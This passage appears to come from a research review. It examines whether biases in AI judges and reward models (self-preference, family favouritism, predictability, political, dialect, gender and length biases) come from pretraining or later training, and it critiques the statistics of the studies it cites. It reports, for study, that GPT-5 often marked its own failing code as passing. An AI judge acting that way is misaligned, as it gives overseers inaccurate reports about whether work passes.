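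Minder and colleagues' other experiments give clearer evidence of persistence. In one, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the written values. The model with early reflections still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, averaged across five articles, while the model without reflections never cited it. In another, they trained the finished models further on chemistry material. This weakened the values in every model, but those with early reflections kept their lead.

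How well the values lasted depended on the later training. The advantage on moral dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning conversations matched the reflections in content and voice, and much of it disappeared when the conversations used the original answers from the source datasets. None of the later training used preference labels, so the study cannot show how training on them would affect the values. Like Tice and colleagues, the researchers gave the models a choice between fixed options, and they read the choice from the options' log-probabilities. A pairwise judge can work the same way, but choosing the better of two answers is a different task from choosing what to do.

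Pretraining text may also change how far the effects of later training spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained models on artificial tasks with varying amounts of misaligned material, then fine-tuned them to misbehave in one narrow area. On the hardest task, more exposure in pretraining roughly doubled the rate of misbehaviour in other areas, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18%.

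## Do judges favour text they find predictable?

Prompted judges may favour answers to which they assign high probability. If they do, the statistics of the pretraining corpus affect their verdicts, because pretraining is where a model first learns which wording to expect. This familiarity hypothesis would also help explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, since models generally assign high probability to text they wrote.

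Researchers often measure predictability by perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token. An average of −0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, as if each token were one of two equally likely options.

A pairwise judge's verdict usually comes from the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" after reading both answers. The log-probabilities of the answers are not part of that calculation, so predictability can influence the verdict only indirectly. For example, a judge might understand unusual text less well, or it might have learned to favour common wording because good answers in its training data often used it.

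### Early evidence from 2024

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, subtracted the human score for each text from the judge's score, then correlated the difference with the text's log-probability. A positive correlation means the judge overrates predictable text. On a task that turns structured data into sentences, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 13B. On grammar correction, it was 0.43 and 0.21.

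In the first task, the bias was weaker for fluency (0.26 and 0.20) than for relevance to the input (0.43 and 0.28). Predictable text is often more fluent, so a judge can reasonably score it higher for fluency, but predictability has little to do with whether a sentence matches the data. Ohi and colleagues could not get log-probabilities from GPT-3.5, so they used Llama 2's instead. GPT-3.5 still showed the larger bias, which suggests that part of the bias is towards text that most language models rate as probable.

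Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in summaries of news articles. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, and those it rated 5 averaged 5.34. For summaries that human experts rated 2 and 5, the averages were 6.80 and 6.36. GPT-4 also gave higher coherence ratings to summaries of more predictable articles, but the experts did not. The perplexities again came from a different model, an older one from OpenAI.

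The third study, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024), linked predictability to judges' preference for their own answers. It used Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people chose between two models' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Two of the other seven judges also clearly favoured their own answers, and three slightly underrated theirs.

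Wataoka and colleagues could also measure each answer's perplexity for six open models. Four of the six favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, and so did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a follow-up. When the researchers compared pairs with similar differences in perplexity, four of the six judges picked an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it. This suggests that predictability matters more than authorship. But the researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because its perplexities were unavailable.

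### Separating self-preference from quality

GPT-4's gap of 52 points could also arise because its answers were usually better. People preferred them in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons (88%). A judge that favoured the qualities that usually made those answers better would often choose GPT-4's answer in the remaining 12% too, even if it had no special preference for its own text.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses human scores to deal with this problem. Its regression predicts a judge's score from the human score for the same answer, the judge's general leniency, a bonus for the judge's own answers and another for answers from its model family. Suppose a judge's scores are 0.8 times the human ones, with a bonus of 0.25 for its own answers. An answer that people score at 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if it did not. If the judge's own answers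 were generally worse, this bonus could raise their average score to match that of other answers, so comparing raw averages would not reveal the bias.

The researchers applied the method to more than 5,000 answers from nine models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models in their families, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

More recent models also differ in whether they favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers that two other AI judges had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each of 20 models picked its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted the rate at which it picked a designated answer when neither answer was its own. The result ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat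 to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models clearly favoured their own answers, and nine favoured other models' answers.

This counts against a simple version of the familiarity hypothesis. In the 2024 study, every judge with measurable perplexity found its own answers more predictable on average than other models' answers, so familiarity alone should push all judges towards self-preference. Familiarity could still be one influence among several. For example, a judge that likes long answers but writes short ones could get a negative score even if it also favoured predictable text. Subtracting Yang and colleagues' baseline does not remove this length preference from the score. Each outside answer can be either the designated answer or its rival, so the effect of length averages out in the baseline.

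Objective tests can rule out some disagreements about quality. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether code passed particular tests, then ran the tests. When GPT-5's own code failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly marked it as passed 38% of the time, compared with about 2% for code from unrelated models. Mistakes by models that code well are harder to spot, which explains some of this gap. But on tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to overlook its own failure as Claude's.

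Pombal and colleagues also checked whether predictability explains self-preference in nine open models. They divided the answers into quarters by perplexity. In the most predictable quarter, judges were 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own code as in unrelated models' code. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and the ratio was 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on instruction-following.

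The code result suggests that something other than predictability is involved, but a quarter of the answers is a broad group, and a judge's own answers may still be the most predictable ones in it. Self-recognition separated the cases better. The ratio was 1.88 on code that judges correctly identified as their own and 0.72 on their own code that they failed to recognise. This does not settle the question either, because a model may recognise its own text partly because it finds that text predictable.

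### A panel in which every family judges every other

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied whether judges favour their own model family. The judges and candidates came from Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and no judge scored its own output, which avoided self-preference. Four families give six possible pairs of candidates, and each of the four judges compared every pair on 194 prompts, in both presentation orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

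Each comparison divides one unit of support between two answers. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, that answer gets the whole unit. If its choice changes with the order, each answer gets half. A candidate's support from a judge is its average share over all the comparisons in which it appears. Because the two shares in each comparison add up to one unit, each judge's average support across the four candidates is always 50%.

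One way to measure family bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the other three. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% and the others 46.0%, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%, a gap of −0.4 points. By this measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair.

But the Qwen candidate was the strongest of the four and the Yi candidate the weakest, so a fair judge would also have given Qwen more support than Yi. Comparing different judges on the same candidate avoids this problem.

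| Candidate | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The Llama difference reflects rounding.) Qwen and Yi now show the same bias. Every candidate gets 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from its own family's judge.

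The algebra shows why this works. Write judge j's support for candidate c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is the candidate's general strength and γ_jc is any extra support from that particular judge. The strengths add up to zero across candidates. The extra support also adds up to zero, both across candidates for each judge and across judges for each candidate. For family f, the two comparisons then give

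- same judge, different candidates: 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)
- same candidate, different judges: 4/3 × γ_ff

The factor of 4/3 appears because, when four numbers add up to zero, the average of any three is minus a third of the fourth. The candidate's strength drops out of the second comparison because all four judges assess the same candidate. In the first comparison, strength adds 8.4 points to Qwen's true bias of 7.6, giving 16.0, and subtracts 8.0 points from Yi's true bias, which is also 7.6, giving −0.4. Across the four families, the result of the first comparison has a correlation of 0.95 with candidate strength.

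The average lift was 6.7 points, and it remained when the researchers controlled for answer length, overall similarity of style and human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. The human check is limited because its two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 items. The size of the lift also varied with the judges and prompts, falling to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge and to 3.9 on one of the three prompt collections, but it stayed positive in all 72 variations of the analysis.

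Position bias probably makes the lift look smaller. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts overall and 78.8% of Gemma's. Each reversal counts as a tie, so any family preference in that pair is lost. The lift was 21.1 points among pairs with consistent verdicts. This is not a corrected estimate, because those pairs are a selected group that includes many more from Qwen than from Gemma.

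### How much of the family bias goes with predictability

Awuni and colleagues also had each judge compute the average log-probability per token for the first 400 characters of every answer it assessed. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%. Answers from the judge's own family were therefore much more predictable to the judge.

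The researchers then tested whether that difference could account for the family bias. In a regression that already controlled for quality, length and style, the coefficient for belonging to the same family was 0.299, equivalent to raising support from 50% to about 57% in an otherwise even contest. When they added the difference in log-probability between the two answers, the coefficient fell by 61%, to 0.116, equivalent to raising support to about 53%. More predictable answers also received more support in the same regression.

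The regression does not establish that predictability causes 61% of the family bias. In this type of regression, adding one predictor can change the other coefficients even when it has no causal connection with the other predictors. Predictability and support could also have a common cause. Suppose one developer's tuning data taught its models to open with a short summary and to value such openings. The judge would then find its relatives' answers predictable and prefer them, but changing only their predictability would not change its verdicts.

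The remaining coefficient of 0.116 is equally hard to interpret. It could reflect a family preference unrelated to predictability, or predictability that the measurement missed, for example in the text after the first 400 characters.

### Preferences between languages

Language offers another test, because pretraining corpora contain far more English than Yoruba or Swahili. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. The judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language, with instructions to ignore the language. A judge that is more accurate when the correct answer is in English is favouring English.

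Most judges favoured English when the question was in English, but they differed when the question was in another language. Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages, still favoured English almost always, while M-Prometheus, a multilingual model trained specifically to judge, almost always favoured the language of the question.

To test whether predictability explains these preferences, Zhou and colleagues needed a measure of perplexity that reflected an answer's content rather than its phrasing. They first asked the judge the question without showing it any options. GPT-4.1 then rewrote each option in the style of the judge's reply, and they measured perplexity only over the part that carried the answer. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the strength of the preference was about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge therefore tended to prefer the more predictable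 answer, as hypothesised, but the correlation accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variance.

The researchers then compared a regression that used only perplexity with one that also included the language of the answer. Adding the language improved the fit most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and only slightly for high-resource ones such as Chinese. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, M-Prometheus was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

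Zhou and colleagues conclude that perplexity alone cannot explain language bias. They also warn that errors in the rewriting step would understate the effect of perplexity and overstate the effect of language. Tokenizers add to this problem because they often split words in low-resource languages into many small pieces, and the later pieces can be easy to predict even when the model is weak in that language.

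A judge's preference for some languages over others could still come from pretraining even if perplexity does not explain it. A judge that saw little Yoruba in its corpus may fail to recognise that a Yoruba answer is correct, however predictable the tokens are. The study therefore provides evidence against only one of the ways the corpus could influence verdicts.

### Response style and later training

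Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, varied the style of the answers and the judge's tuning data, both of which could affect how familiar the answers were to the judge. They measured self-preference as the share of comparisons in which a judge picked its own answer, minus the share in which three other AI models together picked that answer.

In the style experiment, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same style. When the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B judged each other's answers, the rewrite reduced the 8B model's self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points and the 70B model's from 3.3 to 1.4. A humorous rewrite reduced the self-preference of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B from 8.4 to 5.9. These results fit the familiarity hypothesis, since the rewrite removes some of each model's characteristic wording, but the researchers did not measure whether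 it changed how predictable the answers were.

The tuning experiment bears more directly on pretraining. Chen and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 example conversations, then had them judge each other's answers.

| Version of the two models | Llama's self-preference | Qwen's self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned by their own developers | 6.1 points | 7.6 points |
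| Tuned on the same conversations | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |

Both pairs start from the same two pretrained models, so the drop must come from the difference in tuning. The paper gives starting scores of 10.5 and 2.1, apparently for the pretrained models, which suggests that shared tuning reduced Llama's self-preference a lot and Qwen's only a little.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the self-preference left after shared tuning may come from pretraining. That is possible, but with 500 questions, 2.1 and 1.1 points amount to about ten and five verdicts, which chance could explain. A stronger experiment would use many more questions and several pairs of pretrained models.

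In another comparison, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version judged each other's answers. The pretrained model's self-preference was 25.6 points and the tuned model's was 0.2. This gap may overstate the effect of pretraining, because the measure confuses self-preference with poor judgment. If a model's answers deserve to win 20% of the time and the model chooses at random, it will pick them 50% of the time and appear to have a self-preference of 30 points. A pretrained model is likely to be both the weaker writer and the less reliable judge, so the 25.6 points may contain little real preference for its own text. The same problem affects the finding that small models have more self-preference than large ones. It may also affect the style experiment, because rewriting could have narrowed the difference in quality between the two sets of answers.

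### Scoring the same text with the pretrained model

Nearly all the perplexities in these studies come from models that developers had already tuned, and Wataoka and colleagues name both pretraining and later training as possible sources of low perplexity. A judge's preference for predictable text, or for text from its own model family, may therefore not come from pretraining.

Researchers could separate the two sources by scoring each answer twice, once with the judge and once with the pretrained checkpoint behind it:

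log-probability under the judge = log-probability under the pretrained model + change due to later training

Suppose answer A has an average log-probability per token of −1.4 under the pretrained model and −0.7 under the judge, while answer B averages −1.0 under both. If the judge picks A, the verdict fits the hypothesis that judges favour text they find predictable, but A became more predictable than B only during later training. Over many pairs, a regression with the pretrained log-probability and the later change as separate predictors would show which one the verdicts follow.

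None of these studies reports this test, although it would take little compute to run on the crossed panel. The panel has 776 answers (194 prompts with four candidates each), and all four developers have released their pretrained models, so scoring every answer with every model would take 3,104 scores. The test could reuse the original verdicts.

Even a clear link between verdicts and pretrained log-probability would not show whether predictability itself changes the verdict. Awuni and colleagues propose an experiment that varies predictability while holding quality fixed. Researchers could, for example, write paraphrases that people rate as equally good but differ in probability under the pretrained model. The Llama and Qwen models tuned on the same conversations would make suitable judges. If each favoured the paraphrases that were more probable under its own pretrained model, the difference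 between the judges' preferences could not come from their tuning data.

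## Political, dialect and cultural leanings in verdicts and training text

A reward model can favour one side of a political question even when its preference labels have almost nothing to do with politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using reward models trained only to prefer true statements to false ones. If this preference did not come from the labels, the pretrained model is an obvious possible source.

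### Reward models trained on facts

To measure political bias, Fulay and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair contains a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. A reward model counts as left-leaning if it gives the left-leaning statements higher rewards on average.

Three released reward models, trained on ordinary preference labels, all leaned left. The larger ones leaned further left, but the models also differed in starting model, labels and training method, so size may not be the cause.

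The main experiment used purely pretrained Pythia models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained reward models from each size on each of four collections of true and false statements: questions designed to elicit false answers, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and basic facts written by language models. They searched for and removed political content, which they found in about 2% of the first collection and less than 1% of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the reward model still gave higher average rewards to left-leaning statements.

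The earlier toy example, in which labels on detail taught a reward model to favour warmth, shows how this could happen. If pretraining led Pythia to represent true statements as somewhat similar to left-leaning ones, then labels that reward truth will also raise the reward for left-leaning statements.

The reward models could also have learned the preference from wording that correlates with the labels. For example, if false statements and right-leaning ones both use "not" more often, a reward model might score both lower. Fulay and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used only short word sequences. This model showed a similar lean on the machine-written facts, so wording may explain that part of the result. On the other three collections, its results had no clear relationship to the reward models' lean. A model this simple would miss subtler features, such as tone. GPT-3.5 may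 also have made the left-leaning test statements sound more factual.

The results by topic make it harder to argue that the reward models lean left simply because the facts do. The table shows the average reward for right-leaning statements minus that for left-leaning ones, estimated by a regression that allowed the gap to vary by topic, so negative numbers indicate a left lean. The two columns use different reward scales, so numbers can only be compared within a column.

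| Topic | Released reward models | Reward models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

In the reward models trained on facts, the left lean is strongest on labour unions, where the disagreement is more about values, and only slightly stronger than average on climate change. If learning facts pushed a reward model to the left, the lean should be especially strong on climate change, because scientific evidence bears directly on it. The released models do show an especially strong lean there.

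The experiment makes it plausible that the political lean came from something other than the labels, but it doesn't prove that it came from Pythia's corpus. Every run used Pythia, and the researchers did not measure its political lean before training it on the labels. A direct test would be to take models pretrained on different political text and train them on the same true and false statements.

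No one seems to have repeated the experiment with current reward models. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three prompted judges rate the political lean of three sample answers. On a scale where positive means left, they gave the clearly left-leaning answer 50.1 on average, the clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. A judge that treated left-leaning text as neutral should have given the balanced answer a negative score. But there was only one balanced answer, so the result may reflect its wording. Also, a judge that detects a lean doesn't necessarily reward it.

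### Political text in open corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for a political lean in training text. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six English datasets used to train three open models. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with text that had no political content counted as neutral.

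| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining corpus | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, later pretraining corpus | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining corpus | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining corpus | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, instruction data | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

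Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the imbalance is largest in the post-training data. Pythia's corpus has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents among the four pretraining corpora, which fits the results of Fulay and colleagues.

The exact ratios depend on the classifier's errors. It correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones in a set of news articles labelled by people, so it may undercount left-leaning text. But about 94% of the documents in OLMo 3's main corpus count as neutral, so even a low rate of labelling neutral documents as left-leaning would inflate the ratio. If that rate were 1%, correcting the error would lower the corpus's ratio from 1.77 to about 1.34. The direction of the imbalance is more certain, because a separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets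 also found more left-leaning articles in the three corpora where Ceron and colleagues could make one.

The high ratio in the preference data does not show that the labels favour the left. When both answers in a pair lean left, the pair adds two left-leaning texts to the count, but its label only marks which answer was preferred. Bhatia and colleagues found that paired answers in two other preference datasets usually took similar stances.

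Ceron and colleagues then compared the training text with the models' stated views. They had each model respond to 239 policy statements from European voting guides, sampling 2,160 answers per statement across different wordings and instructions. They grouped the results into eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and scored each model on each issue from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support). Another language model classified the stances in the training documents, which gave each dataset a comparable score.

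Across the eight issues, the average correlation between a model's scores and those of its training data was 0.88. For OLMo 3, the only model with data available for every stage, the correlation was 0.91 to 0.92 after pretraining, 0.96 after instruction tuning and 0.93 after preference training, each measured against that stage's data. The pretrained model leaned the same way as the later versions on every issue, though its stances were weaker and two were not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already established the match between data and stances.

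A correlation across eight issues can be high even if the model has learned little from the details of its corpus. Some of the issues are left-leaning policies and others are right-leaning ones, so any two left-leaning sources will tend to support the first group and oppose the second. Suppose a corpus scores 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5 on four left-leaning policies, −0.3, −0.6 and −0.2 on three right-leaning ones, and 0 on the last issue. A model scores 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 on the same left-leaning policies, −0.5, −0.2 and −0.4 on the right-leaning ones, and 0 on the last issue. The correlation is 0.82, even though the model most strongly supports the left-leaning policy that the corpus supports least, and least strongly opposes the right-leaning policy that the corpus opposes most.

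The pretraining corpora are also too similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, to show whether each model resembles its own corpus more than the others. If a model correlates at 0.92 with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, then the model must correlate with the second at 0.77 or higher, even if it was not trained on it. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not establish cause. The OLMo 3 results show that a lean can appear before instruction tuning, which is more informative for this question than the size of the correlation.

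A model's stated views also may not reliably predict its verdicts. Pythia-12B slightly favoured restricting migration in Ceron and colleagues' test, but the smaller Pythia models that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts gave higher rewards, on average, to left-leaning statements about immigration. This contrast is only suggestive because Pythia-12B gave many invalid answers.

The political views a model states can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six recent chat models leaned left on three political tests but moved right when the asker appeared to be a conservative Republican. Judging prompts usually give no hint of the asker's politics, so a model's lean in conversation may differ from its lean in verdicts.

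### The argument from the aims of alignment

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that chat models lean left because developers commonly train them to be helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which Hagendorff sees as closely matching progressive values. Honesty means following expert consensus, which some right-wing positions reject, for example on climate change. Developers' stated aims largely leave out values that conservatives emphasise more, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. Hagendorff therefore thinks that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a flaw are arguing against alignment.

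The argument makes one claim about values and another about causes. The claim about values depends on how developers define harm. A developer who gave more weight to threats to public order or religious tradition could train a model for harmlessness and get a different lean, so the argument applies more to current definitions than to alignment in general. The claim about causes, the one that bears on where a judge's preferences come from, is that the lean appears to enter during training after pretraining and is not simply absorbed from web text.

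The evidence on the second claim is mixed. OLMo 3's pretrained version already leaned left. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) likewise reports that pretrained models' policy recommendations mostly leaned left, though generally less than chat models' did. But Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained models leaned more to the right and moved left with fine-tuning. Later training may therefore strengthen a lean in some models and create one in others.

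The best evidence that later training matters comes from judgments about countries rather than political parties. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the pretrained and chat versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models read about a dispute, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers also asked which had acted less justifiably, swapped the countries' roles and order, and kept only scenarios where the two questions usually produced opposite answers.

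The pretrained Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral towards China, scoring −0.15 on a log-odds scale where 0 is neutral. The chat version scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Later training moved the models of three of the four Chinese developers towards China and those of all three Western developers away from it, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

Each comparison is between two versions of the same model, so the pretraining corpus alone cannot explain these shifts. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates after pretraining, but their pretrained models were not all neutral. The six they describe as near neutral had scores as low as −0.73, or odds of about 2 to 1 against China. They also accept that a pretrained model may have a bias their multiple-choice questions do not detect. Later training could bring out such a bias, much as labels on facts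 may have brought out a political association in Pythia.

If developers' aims determine a model's political lean, developers with different aims should produce models with different leans. Meta says it wants to remove political bias from its Llama models, and Llama 4 Maverick had the mildest left lean of the six models in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. It averaged −0.42 on the Political Compass Test, scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right), while the others averaged between −1.10 and −1.23. Elon Musk's company xAI has presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" models, but evaluations of Grok conflict. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that some place it with the left-leaning majority, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. These models also differ in their pretraining data, so even a consistent difference in lean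 could not be attributed to the developers' aims alone.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by training models on every combination of two pretraining corpora and two sets of preference labels. The corpora would differ only in their political text. One set of labels would reward honesty and harmlessness, and the other something unrelated, such as correct arithmetic. If the aims of alignment produce the lean, it should appear with the honesty and harmlessness labels whichever corpus the model was trained on. If the corpus produces the lean, it should change with the corpus under either set of labels.

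The lean might also appear only when a model is trained on both honesty labels and a corpus that links truth with left-leaning views. Hagendorff cites an experiment by Fulay and colleagues in support, but the result also fits this combined explanation, because the experiment used one pretraining corpus and only truth labels.

A third set of labels could test how easily direct political feedback overrides the lean. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) provides a suitable design. It bases synthetic feedback on how Democrats or Republicans answered 500 survey questions, then tests on 160 others.

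### Whose opinions reward models match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven released reward models with survey answers from 60 groups of Americans. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted these scores into percentages and measured how closely they matched the percentage of each group that chose each answer.

The seven reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The match with these two groups is hard to reconcile with a simple left lean, especially since two of the models, UltraRM and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, were among the three released models that leaned left in Fulay and colleagues' test.

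The measure may explain part of the difference. Suppose a reward model gives two answers nearly equal scores, which convert to probabilities of about 50% each. A group that splits 55 to 45 then gets a match of 0.95, and a group that splits 80 to 20 gets 0.70. The first group scores higher because its members are more evenly split, whichever answer most of them prefer. This could also be why groups with more extreme political views tended to match poorly, and why different reward models ranked the groups similarly.

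Elle did not vary the starting model and the labels separately, so the results cannot show which produced the match. The models differed most clearly in a separate test on stereotypes, where the correct answer was sometimes "unknown" because the text did not say. OpenAssistant's reward model built on DeBERTa tended to choose the stereotyped answer, while its two built on Pythia tended to choose "unknown". The starting model is one possible reason, but the labels may have differed too.

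### African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 released reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used rules to convert the prompts and answers in 1,843 benchmark items from mainstream English. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Every reward model was less accurate on the converted text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

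The reward models also scored the converted answers lower than the originals, even when the prompt was in African American Language. A chat model trained on such rewards would learn to answer speakers of the dialect in mainstream English.

The results were mixed on text that people had written. Some reward models preferred the mainstream version, a slightly larger number preferred the African American one, and several had no strong preference. These texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, a format that is rare in reward model training. The converted text also has a weakness. Speakers of the dialect rated the output of one conversion method as only moderately natural, so part of the penalty may be for odd wording and not for the dialect.

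Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference data and suggest that this partly explains the drop in accuracy. They also warn that alignment may hide racial biases from pretraining without removing them. Their study did not vary the starting model and the labels separately, but their results allow a rough comparison. Four of the reward models were built on Llama 3 8B, and their accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points, so pretraining alone cannot explain the size of the drop. Two reward models from one group of developers, built on Llama 3 and Mistral, both lost 2 points. These few cases suggest that later training has an important influence, but they do not rule out a bias that all the pretrained models share.

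### Gender-diverse identities before and after preference training

In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues (2025) come closer to a controlled comparison. They studied two Llama and two Pythia models that one developer had trained with DPO on the same three preference datasets, either directly after pretraining or after supervised fine-tuning. The comparison therefore varied the starting model but not the preference data.

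In one test, the models continued sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier marked each continuation as positive, neutral or negative about the person. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models wrote negative continuations about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people than about people with binary identities.

| Starting model | Pretrained only | DPO only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
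|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Ovalle and colleagues emphasise that later training often made the bias worse. The table also shows that the four models became more alike. The models' bias figures spanned about 11 points after pretraining but only 2.4 after fine-tuning and DPO, mainly because the Llama models' bias rose to roughly the level of the Pythia models'. Shared later training removed most of the difference left by pretraining, but every model still had a substantial bias.

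The second test is more relevant to judging because it used each model's implicit reward. Ovalle and colleagues took 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences that differed only in whether they described a gender-diverse or a binary group. Seven of the eight trained models gave the higher reward to the sentence about the gender-diverse group significantly more than half the time, and the most biased model did so 92% of the time.

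Ovalle and colleagues then checked whether these choices followed the preferences each model had before DPO. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.21 for the Llama models and from −0.37 to −0.01 for the Pythia models. The researchers interpreted the positive correlations as a sign that the Llama models preserved earlier bias, and the negative ones as a sign that training corrected it.

The implicit reward does not support that reading, because it measures how training changed a model, not what it kept. Suppose a model gives the sentence about the gender-diverse group twice the probability of the other, and DPO changes neither probability. Both implicit rewards are then zero, so the test finds no preference even though the model has kept all of its bias. If DPO instead halved every such gap in log-probability, the correlation would be strongly negative, though the model would still favour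 the same sentences. The positive correlations for Llama therefore suggest that DPO tended to push the models slightly further in the direction they already leaned. Even the largest, 0.21, accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the models' choices.

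## Length and style: what audits and edits of preference labels show

Few preference labels compare political positions or dialects, but almost every labelled pair contains a longer answer and a shorter one. A reward model therefore has far more opportunity to learn about length from the labels than about politics or dialect. Researchers usually blame the labels for length bias, the tendency to favour longer answers beyond what their quality warrants.

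### Longer answers in the labels

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that the chosen answers in 14 common preference datasets were generally longer than the rejected ones. They argue that annotators prefer detailed answers and that reward models then learn to reward length instead of detail. Human taste can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4 supplied the labels in some of these datasets and another reward model supplied them in one. The datasets also overlap, since two are versions of the same collection and others merge existing ones.

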